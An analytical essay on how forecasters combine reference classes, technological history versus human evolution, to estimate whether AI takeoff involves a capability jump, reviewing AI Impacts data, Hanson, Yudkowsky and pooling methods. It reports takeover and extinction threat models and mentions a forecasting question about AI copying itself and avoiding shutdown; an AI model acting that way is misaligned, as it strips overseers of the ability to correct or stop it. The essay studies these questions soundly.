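# Combining Multiple Reference Classes in Forecasting AI Takeoff

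## The two comparisons for AI takeoff and the problem of choosing between them

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. No complete takeoff has happened yet, so forecasters judge how abrupt it will be by comparison with the past. Some compare AI with biological evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain seem to have produced, quickly by evolutionary standards, an animal that can reach the moon. These forecasters tend to expect a sudden takeoff. Others tend not to, because they compare AI with ordinary technologies such as ships, guns and computers, which mostly improve in small steps.

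A forecaster could use both comparisons by averaging their answers, letting evidence decide how much weight each deserves, or asking which comparison each feature of AI resembles. Critics reply that combining them only moves the choice between them into the choice of weights, where it is harder to see. Judging that dispute requires knowing what the two comparisons are supposed to predict and how much data supports each.

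### Fast takeoff and discontinuous takeoff

The comparisons differ over jumps, or discontinuities, which are gains in capability far larger than the earlier trend would give in the same time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, measures jumps in years. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) counts how many years of progress at the old rate would have given the same improvement. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or a hundred years of progress, in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The example is from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of the historical record that the group last substantially updated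 in 2020.

A fast takeoff need not include a jump, meaning a sudden rise above the past trend in either capability or its growth rate. World economic output over the last ten thousand years roughly fits a single hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate itself keeps rising. The Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a chart of that period, but it lies on the same curve as the centuries before it. An AI takeoff with that shape could be over in a few years without a jump.

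A takeoff can be fast without a jump, and confusing the two garbles the public debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI systems speeding up AI research until they far outstrip people, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The two teams disagree about nearly everything that matters for the next decade, but they agree that the automation of AI research will grow without a "singular, discontinuous moment", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it. The AI Futures Project's own model contains only continuous curves, though they rise very fast. Its reply compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. A low probability of a jump therefore doesn't imply a slow takeoff,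 and the probabilities discussed from here on are probabilities of a jump.

### The technology class

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to base a prediction on. For AI takeoff, the technology class is the set of earlier engineered technologies.

One reason to expect that record to be mostly smooth is that a technology usually consists of many smaller innovations and still works, a bit worse, with one of them missing. When many groups are working on a problem from different angles, somebody who can do a thing well next year can generally do it slightly less well a month or two earlier. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus hit harder and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately, and the musket and the rifle came later. Single inventions arrived quickly, but guns as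 a whole improved gradually. Exceptions tend to come where few people are trying, as with powered flight around 1900, or where the physics means nothing happens until all the pieces are in place, as with the atomic bomb.

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known current defenders of treating AI as one more powerful technology, and they compare it to electricity. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as the analogy and expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. Their *Guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument as a claim about a long causal chain: developers find a method, somebody builds products on it, users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model does not remove the limits outside the model. Narayanan and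 Kapoor hold that this would remain true even if AI systems began to improve themselves, and they reject fast-takeoff scenarios.

That argument concerns effects much more than capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that impacts will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their thesis. Because a jump, as defined above, is a gain in capability, their position supports a low probability of a jump less directly than its place in the debate suggests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, grants that impacts may well arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not imply AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically sound, but it may not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

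The best data on capability itself come from AI Impacts. Its researchers gathered candidates for abrupt progress from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each candidate, they looked for metrics with usable historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. They then decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, and compared every new data point with the extrapolation. They counted a jump as large if it equaled at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and as robust if it seemed to them clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

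The search covered 38 trends in about 21 areas. It turned up 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead of schedule, and ten of these produced a jump that was both large and robust. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, goes through the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
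- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor that works at over 90 kelvin

Of the other 53 events, five caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 occurred in trends too noisy, short or sparse for anyone to be confident.

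The researchers went looking for jumps, so their trends are jumpier than technology in general. AI Impacts therefore treats the base rate from these numbers (how often an outcome occurred among the members of a reference class) as a loose upper bound. A smaller error runs in the other direction, because the data for some trends cover only a short period and may miss earlier jumps. A rougher survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and supposed that about a third would hold up under closer study. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which its author still thought might be too high.

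Even if the selection were perfect, the same data would give several base rates. Grace reports four:

| How one counts large, robust jumps | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of trends with at least one | 32% |
| Share of all progress that arrived through them | 14% |
| Share of new data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |

Which figure is relevant depends on the question being asked about takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, the yearly figure implies about a 1% chance of a jump during that time. If the question is whether AI will pass a particular level of capability in a jump, the 14% figure is the closer match. Readers are most likely to remember the 32% figure, but it fits neither question because it covers whole histories, some of them centuries long.

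The choice of metric matters as much. Aircraft speed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, and it was 19 years. The speed of crossing the Atlantic with a military payload jumped by 351 years' worth of progress in 1919, even though the same aeroplanes lie behind both trends. Grace explains that planes had been getting faster all along but could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than ships. Their steady gains in speed therefore appeared as a jump in the transatlantic record once they had enough range.

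In a 2021 revision of the survey, AI Impacts sorted the trends by type. It found a large jump, robust or not, in 11 of 16 trends (69%) about product features, such as the size of ships, and in none of the six trends about how well a product does its main job. A forecaster can therefore cite a rate of 69% or zero, depending on whether they think of AI capability as a feature or as main-job performance. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the 2012 advance in image recognition, showed no jump of even ten years, though the image-recognition comparison uses only two earlier years of data.

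Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the shape of the curve one expects. Royal Navy ships of the line show 17 jumps in tonnage and displacement if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one expects hyperbolic growth. Under hyperbolic growth, the *Great Eastern*'s jump also shrinks from around 400 years to 11 or 13. This is a problem for anyone who expects AI progress to be hyperbolic, because one forecaster could count an event as a jump while another counts it as part of the trend.

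### The evolution class

The evolution class compares AI with the biological evolution of intelligence, especially the step from apes to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the basic argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They answer the question in the page's title with "Probably."

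Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It grew gradually over many generations, yet the gap between what humans and chimpanzees can do became enormous in a short time by the standards of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that at some point a small increase in the same underlying stuff carried our ancestors past a threshold. They argue that if this can happen with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

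Yudkowsky and Soares use a nuclear chain reaction as their model for a threshold. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. If an average of 0.99 of them do, less than a ten-thousandth of the original neutron population remains after a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, the population grows about twenty-thousandfold, though the physics of a single collision is much the same. Smooth curves in AI benchmarks therefore do not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, because an input can rise smoothly while the output jumps. They add that nobody knows which change took humans past such a threshold (language, abstract concepts, or a mixture in which every part had to be good enough), so nobody can say how near AI is to a similar point. They also say that their main case for danger does not depend on takeoff being fast.

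This argument from past cases is weak because it rests on a single case, whereas the technology class, though messy, provides a sample of cases. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to what was observed. One jump in one case then gives (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%. A forecaster who already thought jumps were rare might add one imaginary jump and nine imaginary non-jumps, which gives 2/11, or 18%. Both calculations use the same record, so the estimates differ because of what the forecaster believed before looking at it.

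It is also disputed whether the one case was a jump. AI Impacts points out that evolution was selecting for the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, not for science or engineering, and that it is quite unclear whether humans were so far ahead of earlier hominids on that metric. The researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar reply. Human success may also owe more to groups using language to share what they learn than to cleverer individuals. If so, the jump was in culture, and AI systems that learned from human writing have already benefited from it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for systems that had some of both from the start, but they do not rule out other thresholds ahead.

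### How forecasters use a class, and where the method sticks

In reference class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, finds how outcomes were distributed among them, and then places the present case in that distribution. For example, someone estimating the cost of a new railway would check how far finished railways overran their budgets and add a similar margin to the estimate. Psychologists call this the outside view. The inside view is prediction from a model of how the case itself works, such as the engineer's plan for this railway, with its list of tasks and prices. The outside view is well regarded because planners' inside views are regularly too optimistic.

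Choosing a reference class is nearly automatic for railways, but for AI the choice determines the forecast. AI is software, a general-purpose technology, an object of military competition, and a form of intelligence that came out of a long process of trial and selection. Each description puts it in a different class with a different record. This is an example of the reference class problem, in which one case belongs to many classes that give different probabilities for it. Philosophers have proposed rules for picking the right class but haven't settled on one.

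When no rule determines which reference class to use, people play "reference class tennis", a term from a 2009 dispute about AI forecasting. One side says that AI is a technology and technologies improve gradually, while the other says that AI is a new kind of mind and the last new kind of mind, humans, took over the planet. Neither side has to concede, because both classes are real and each side can keep citing the one it prefers.

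The evolution class is also a slightly odd outside view. One event hardly gives a base rate, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gets most of its persuasive force from the threshold, which is a claim about how intelligence works. The argument is therefore closer to an inside view with a historical example. The technology class also relies on a mechanism, the many small components, but it would still provide some evidence if nobody understood why technologies improve smoothly. So a forecaster who combines the two classes is combining a poor sample of technologies with a theory of intelligence that has one supporting case.

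### An invented example, and three tests for a combination

Suppose the technology class gives a 5% chance of a jump during takeoff, and the evolution class gives 60%. Both numbers are invented for illustration. As the table above shows, the real technology data could yield anything from about 1% to 32%, depending on how one counts, and the evolution data could yield almost anything.

Pooling combines several probabilities for the same event into one. The simplest way is a weighted average. The forecaster chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the evolution class, and the pooled chance of a jump is then 0.60*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*), or 0.05 + 0.55*w*. Equal weights give 32.5%, a weight of 0.1 on evolution gives 10.5%, and a weight of 0.9 gives 54.5%.

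Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a number is often better than a refusal to choose. They warn that seeking a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027* risks mixing coherent worldviews into an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But some mixtures are surely more careless than others, and the three tests below are meant to tell them apart. The tests are proposed here and are not an established standard in the field. They are minimum conditions, so a combination could pass all of them and still be wrong.

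To pass the source test, the weights must come from something other than the conclusion the forecaster would like to reach. In the invented example, a forecaster who can choose *w* freely can get any answer between 5% and 60%. Someone who already feels that the chance of a jump is 50% can set *w* at 0.82 and present that hunch as the output of a method. Weights would pass if they were based on how well each kind of comparison has predicted other things, or on a rule the forecaster fixed before seeing what it implied. The source also has to be relevant. Weighting by the number of recorded cases, 38 trends against one event, would put the pooled chance at about 6%, but the number of trends mostly reflects how much effort AI Impacts spent on collecting them.

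The grouping test checks whether the result stays the same when the same cases are sorted differently. With equal weights again, splitting the technology class into military and civilian technology, each still at 5%, makes three classes and lowers the average from 32.5% to 23.3%. Splitting the evolution class instead, into the growth of the brain and the arrival of language, each at 60%, raises the average to 41.7%. Neither split adds any information about AI, so the average partly reflects how the cases were sorted.

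The evidence test requires a forecaster to be able to name, in advance, an observation that would shift the pooled number, and to say in which direction. For example, a long run of smooth progress on broad measures of AI capability might count against the evolution class, and a large jump on one of those measures might count in its favour. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the first example, because on their account the curve looks smooth right up to the threshold. That disagreement is legitimate, but it has to be settled before the data come in. Even if 32.5% sounds reasonable, a forecaster fails the test if they split the weight evenly because both sides have a point and would split it evenly again after any possible decade of AI progress.

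## The case against mixing

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky would both refuse to average the two comparisons, for nearly opposite reasons. In late 2008 they argued in a series of blog posts about whether AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, and much of the argument was about method. Hanson wanted to forecast AI from regularities already measured. Yudkowsky wanted to reason about what causes progress, and expected those regularities to break. Neither was writing about averaging 5% with 60%, but if either is right about method, at least one of those numbers should not be in the average.

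### Hanson's growth modes

Mechanisms for the far future are easier to invent than to test. Hanson therefore recommends testing ideas "nearby", on questions where we know a lot, and applying only the ones that survive to distant questions. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote in a 2008 post that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes at length. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) adds that people who imagine the details of a future event forget how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning.

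Economists routinely use exponential growth to describe particular periods. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, borrowed this idea and asked whether a handful of such periods, or growth modes, could describe all of human history. He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Nobody recorded production for most of that time, so the early figures come from population estimates, on the assumption that output per head barely changed. Three modes fit the series with an average error of 1.7%. The best single hyperbola, a curve on which the Industrial Revolution is part of the trend, has an error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004.

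| Growth mode | Time for world product to double | When it began to dominate | Doublings of world product it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The industrial figures look odd because Hanson's model puts the present in the middle of a long, slow transition. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and in the model that time was falling toward 6.3 years. He places the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size every 34 million years, before the hunting mode. With that mode included, each mode is between 140 and 250 times faster than the one before it.

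Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size or density, or a technology that is still too expensive, and that once the mode takes hold, the whole economy speeds up to match. If the next speed-up is about as large as one of the last three, world product will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. In his 2008 post, Hanson widened the range to a week to a month and expected the transition itself to take a few years at most.

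Hanson's favourite picture of that economy has software copies of human brains doing the work, since a firm could turn computers into skilled workers almost at once. So although he resisted Yudkowsky's predictions about self-improving AI, he also expects a jump, but in the growth rate of the whole economy. His reference class doesn't match either of the report's two comparisons, because it includes animal brains and humans, which would belong to the evolution class, as well as farming and industry, which would belong to the technology class.

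### Yudkowsky's appeal to causes

Yudkowsky starts from the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment that held while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted more inflation to push unemployment down, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a regularity observed under one policy may not hold under another, and that forecasters should model the underlying behaviour.

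Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about technological trends. Human brains of essentially constant design produced the entire record, so it can't show what happens when the researchers themselves get faster or better. His main example is Moore's law, roughly the doubling of computing power every 18 months. If the researchers ran on the computers they were improving, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, only that faster engineers should beat the old trend. He thinks minds a million times faster than ours are physically possible. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if it still took 18 months to design the next chip.

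In *The Weak Inside View* (2008) he describes this as predicting a "qualitative speedup" and nothing more exact. He defends the approach in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic. The critic points out that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon without any earlier landings to average, because they could calculate how the parts would behave.

In 2013 Yudkowsky argued against estimating the probability of explosive AI growth by counting how many past growth records were explosive and how many were gradual. Among the records he listed, chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, but our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that these growth curves are not random draws from a common pool, and that AI's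 will not be one either. Each record had its own causes. Since all of them are true at once, he concluded, they must describe different parts of one complicated relationship between effort and results, and a good model has to fit them all.

This objection to averaging is more serious than any in Hanson. An average treats the history of ships and the evolution of humans as competing answers to one question, when each may be right under different conditions. But an average can still be meaningful. Suppose, keeping the invented numbers, that a jump has a 5% chance if AI depends on many separate parts and a 60% chance if one general ability is enough. A forecaster who considers the two conditions equally likely should say 32.5%. The weights are then probabilities about how AI works, which people can debate and sometimes check.

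### Reference class tennis

The phrase "reference class tennis" comes from a 2009 thread about climate science on LessWrong, a forum that hosted many of these arguments. A user named taw liked Hanson's observation that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong, which would favour the climate scientists. But one could also class them with highly politicised science, or with people who predict doom on scientific grounds, and taw thought both groups had terrible records, though other users disputed this. taw could see no rule for choosing a class unless the parties agree on one beforehand, as they can when they forecast the cost of a public project. Another user asked whether a bear is dangerous, given that most land mammals are not but most carnivorous predators are.

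Yudkowsky replied that a remarkable number of disputes end in a game of reference class tennis. He suspected that people form a view by intuition and then, when they have to explain it, point to the cases their intuition learned from. His own rule was to stop trading reference classes and look at how the thing itself works. Other users were already proposing ways to mix classes. One suggested updating a starting probability on the evidence from every class that fits, while discounting for overlap between them.

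The argument soon turned to AI. taw put the expected "singularity", a drastic break brought about by technology, in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Hanson was already using his growth modes as a reference class. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky offered a class he would use if he had to choose one, whose only members are the origin of life and the arrival of human design. He added that somebody's class will always look right after the event. People will compare AI to the origin of life if it takes off suddenly, to agriculture if the economy speeds up, and to a failed prophecy if nothing happens.

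By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned this into two complaints. The first was that everyone who takes the outside view seems to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious class was Moore's law. Yudkowsky took the disagreement as a sign that people were extrapolating across too large a gap. He conceded that people also disagree about causes, but said he has some idea of how to examine a proposed cause and check it against evidence. When two people choose different classes, he found, each more or less keeps his own and the discussion ends.

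Yudkowsky's second complaint was that the answers are too specific. He thought nobody should be able to say that the next growth mode will double the economy in between a month and a year. He noticed that this amounts to "I don't know, so you can't know either", and called such arguments suspect. Hanson's own revisions support the complaint better. In June 1998, Hanson (1998) estimated a doubling time of between one month and four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. By May 2000, he had replaced the oldest population estimates and preferred a different formula, which gave a range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, entirely below the earlier one.

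### When a comparison is only an analogy

Yudkowsky had been making a more basic objection since at least 2005, when he told Hanson in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that an outside view needs past cases that are close to repeated draws from the same source, and that the arrival of AI had none. In his view, everything else is analogy, which people tend to choose after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need to meet such a strict standard. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that supposedly resembled nothing before them, counting how many came true and how soon, and then running a regression on the predictions' other features. Yudkowsky answered that whoever makes up such a class already has a good idea of what it will show, and asked why Hanson shouldn't just as well use predictions by people whose names end in N.

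The regression Hanson suggests is itself a kind of mixing, since it combines many features using weights estimated from the data. He objects to untested ideas but not to combining tested ones.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued that people should drop the phrase "outside view" and name what they were doing. He had seen it used for trend lines, deference to experts and a feeling that a claim was too weird, among other things, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He described analogy as like a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the resemblance loose. His example was someone torn between thinking of AI as a technology and thinking of it as a new intelligent species, which is almost exactly the choice between the technology class and the evolution class.

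Kokotajlo also criticised the common method of combining outside-view and inside-view estimates and weighting them all by intuition. People credit this method to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, but Kokotajlo says it is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments.

Responses were mixed. One reviewer thought a permanent ban was far too strong, because remembering to take the outside view had often improved his own judgements. Yudkowsky proposed in a comment on the post that a comparison is an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. Someone objected that even treating this year's Christmas shopping as a repeat of last year's takes a judgement, though a much easier one. That seems right, and it means that classes and analogies differ in degree.

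Yudkowsky's rule gives strange results for the technology and evolution classes. AI Impacts' collection includes a pyramid, a telegraph cable and a superconductor, and AI isn't obviously more different from any of these than they are from one another. The technology class therefore passes, largely because its members vary so much. But it fails badly if we compare technologies by who improves them, because humans improved every earlier technology and AI may improve itself. The evolution class has a single main case, so there are no differences between members to compare AI against, and it can only be an analogy.

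If neither comparison is a proper class, then 5% and 60% are somebody's judgements about what each comparison implies, not base rates. There is nothing wrong with averaging judgements, but the record of reference class forecasting on railways and Christmas shopping doesn't support the result. A forecaster could present 32.5% as the midpoint of two opinions, but calling it the outside view on takeoff would claim too much. Adding more analogies of the same quality wouldn't fix this.

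### What each refusal leaves undecided

Applying Hanson's rule requires deciding which ideas have passed the nearby test. Exponential growth surely has. But his forecast also depends on successive speed-ups resembling one another, and the only evidence for that is three speed-ups. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue compared this to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four winners.

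The forecast also depends far too much on the choice of formula. Hanson fitted his 54 data points in two ways. The simpler formula adds four exponentials together, misses by 1.8% on average, and suggests that the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The formula he prefers, which lets an old mode and a new one help or replace each other, has the same number of adjustable parameters and misses by 1.7%, but gives doubling times of about two weeks. Two formulas that fit almost equally well thus give forecasts up to 160 times apart. In the discussion below *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a researcher who had modelled long-run growth wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

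It is also hard to see what would count against the growth modes. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In 2008 Hanson described the next mode as perhaps overdue. He concedes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that his theory isn't as testable as one in physics.

Other ideas pass the nearby test too. Kurzweil can say that Moore's law held for decades, and AI Impacts has 38 measured trends, most of them without a large jump. Hanson's rule would exclude much speculation, but it leaves several respectable candidates that imply different forecasts, and it offers no way to choose between them. Philosophers from Hans Reichenbach to Alan Hájek have discussed this problem in general terms.

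In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Plato raises the best objection to Yudkowsky's own method when he asks how well causal reasoning about poorly understood things has worked in the past. Plato's critic cannot cite a track record. He admits that engineers succeed because they understand their parts precisely, and that without such understanding, even a tentative conclusion requires extremely lopsided reasons. AI researchers do not understand their systems the way bridge builders understand steel. Plato ends by suggesting that two people who argue about causes may merely come to agree on something foolish.

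A causal story also leaves plenty of room for selection. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe one that ends in a slowdown because good ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, research productivity halves about every 13 years. Yudkowsky's counterargument is that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to stop an AI takeoff would also imply, wrongly, that human engineers could never have made chips improve exponentially. This argument works fairly well for chips, where computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment, but less well for science in general, where Yudkowsky himself suspects that exponentially more research produces about the same progress each year. A forecaster then has to decide whether AI research is more like chip-making or science in general, which is very close to choosing a reference class.

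Yudkowsky's conclusion also doesn't settle how likely a jump is. A takeoff can be fast without one, so someone who accepts everything he says about Moore's law could still put the chance of a jump at 5% or 60%.

### Whether argument brings the sides together

If disputes about causes are easier to settle, as Yudkowsky hopes, people who argue about them at length should move closer together. His own dispute with Hanson counts against this, since he wrote in 2008 that he did not know how to take it further. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the best organised attempt at such a debate, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The study recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks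 in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, and the median worried participant gave a 25% chance. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of that small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited new political and public attention to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

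The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. These starting points closely resemble the technology class and the evolution class, and eight weeks of serious argument barely changed anyone's position on them.

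Evidence about AI might narrow the gap more than argument, but the participants did not expect it to do much soon. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, one of the most useful was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, on average. The study also concerned catastrophe, not jumps, and the organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so it can't show how often people converge in general.

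*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On existential risk, claims about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts another 26%. Claims about current facts made up only 19%, although they were 39% of the premises. Yudkowsky might welcome this result, since people already seem to be arguing about causes.

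But comparisons with the past are also among the roots of the disagreement. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, answers that an existential disaster allows no second chance. The models classified the question of whether LeCun's pattern applies as "factual", but it is a dispute over a reference class. Koçak and colleagues expect research and critical tests to narrow causal disagreements, but their data can't show whether that happens because they compared recorded statements, often by people who had never debated each other.

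Fisher and Severini are more pessimistic. They trace disagreement about AI to different views of technological history, and hold that science cannot prove the answers to the underlying questions. They cite a long dispute between Kurzweil, who sees exponential progress, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees S-curves that will flatten. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the flattening will take. But this example suggests that some of these views can be tested piece by piece. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%. One miss doesn't refute S-curves, but a long list of such predictions could help a forecaster judge how far to trust S-curves.

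Hanson and Yudkowsky can each decline to mix because each trusts his own method. Someone who finds both partly convincing, and has seen neither persuade the other, lacks that confidence. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), the researcher Luke Muehlhauser quoted both men and proposed using many reference classes and models together.

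## Weighting and averaging the comparisons

A forecast based on one reference class fails completely if that class is bad. *Model Combination and Adjustment* therefore recommends consulting several classes and giving more weight to the more relevant ones. Muehlhauser notes that most people do this when choosing a restaurant in a city they don't know. They read reviews, ask a friend and remember that they usually like Asian food, and they rely most on whichever of these has best predicted their enjoyment. Nate Silver forecasts elections this way, and the best political forecasters in Tetlock's early research tended to do the same.

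Diners can learn from experience whether to trust the friend or the reviews more, but nobody has lived through a series of AI takeoffs, so forecasters need another way to set the weights. Muehlhauser thinks a reference class works best when its members have a similar causal structure to the new case. But to judge how relevant ships or apes are by that standard, a forecaster needs some idea of how AI works, which Hanson and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on.

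Muehlhauser also lets forecasters adjust the combined result for what they know about a particular case. For example, someone who chooses a Thai restaurant and then eats miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, should no longer expect to enjoy the meal, however good the reviews were. This adjustment is safe because chemists know what the fruit does to the tongue. Few claims about takeoff are nearly as well understood, and if forecasters can adjust the result freely, the weighting serves no purpose.

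In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), the superforecaster David Manheim shows how quickly the candidate classes multiply. He asks what Tesla's share price will be in six months. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but it was $1,800 when he wrote. Few other shares have risen ninefold in a year, and none of them looks much like Tesla. He also asks how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68, but Kim's brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. The best class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member.

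Manheim concludes that every reference class comes from a model of the world, so a demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes for the same dictator. He expects a dozen AI researchers to suggest at least a dozen classes for the effects of AI. He knows no way to tell in advance which class is right, so he consults several.

The staff of one forecasting course worked through such a case when they estimated whether Will Smith's memoir, *Will*, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in a particular week. It had been number one the week before. In six weeks of charts, 5 of 15 books in the top three stayed in the top three the following week, but only 1 of 5 number ones did. Two narrower classes, which also took account of a book's rank two weeks earlier, gave 1 in 4 and 1 in 2. One staff member scored each class out of ten for its size and its similarity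 to *Will*, and the weighted average was about 30%.

A more careful version corrects each class for any known bias and then gives it a weight of 1 / (*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*N* − 1)), where *p* is the rate observed in the class, *N* is the number of cases, and *σ* is the forecaster's guess at how far the class's true rate might be from the rate that applies to the new case. A class gets less weight if it has few members or if it differs a lot from the new case, which makes *σ* large. This version gave 34%, and allowing for overlap between the classes raised it to 36%. A colleague had noticed that autobiographies often stay in the top three for a while and that this one was unusually popular, and put the chance well above 50%. The book stayed in the top three. One success is weak evidence, but finding a better class changed the forecast far more than refining the weights did.

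The formula can't be applied to takeoff. The evolution class has one main case, so *N* − 1 is zero and the sampling term is undefined. The two sides are also arguing about the value of *σ* for each class.

### Three pooling rules

A forecaster who has chosen weights still needs a rule for combining the probabilities. The table shows three rules for pooling the invented chances of a jump, 5% from the technology class and 60% from the evolution class. Two of the rules use odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5% becomes 1/19 and 60% becomes 3/2. In the formulas, *t* and *e* are the probabilities from technology and evolution, *T* and *E* are the corresponding odds, and *w* is the weight on evolution, set here at one half.

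| Pooling rule | Formula | Situation it suits | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | *we* + (1 − *w*)*t* | One class is right and nobody knows which | 32.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | *E*ʷ × *T*¹⁻ʷ | The figures are two opinions about one event | 22% |
| Multiplication | *E* × *T* ÷ starting odds | The figures rest on independent evidence | 7%, starting from even odds |

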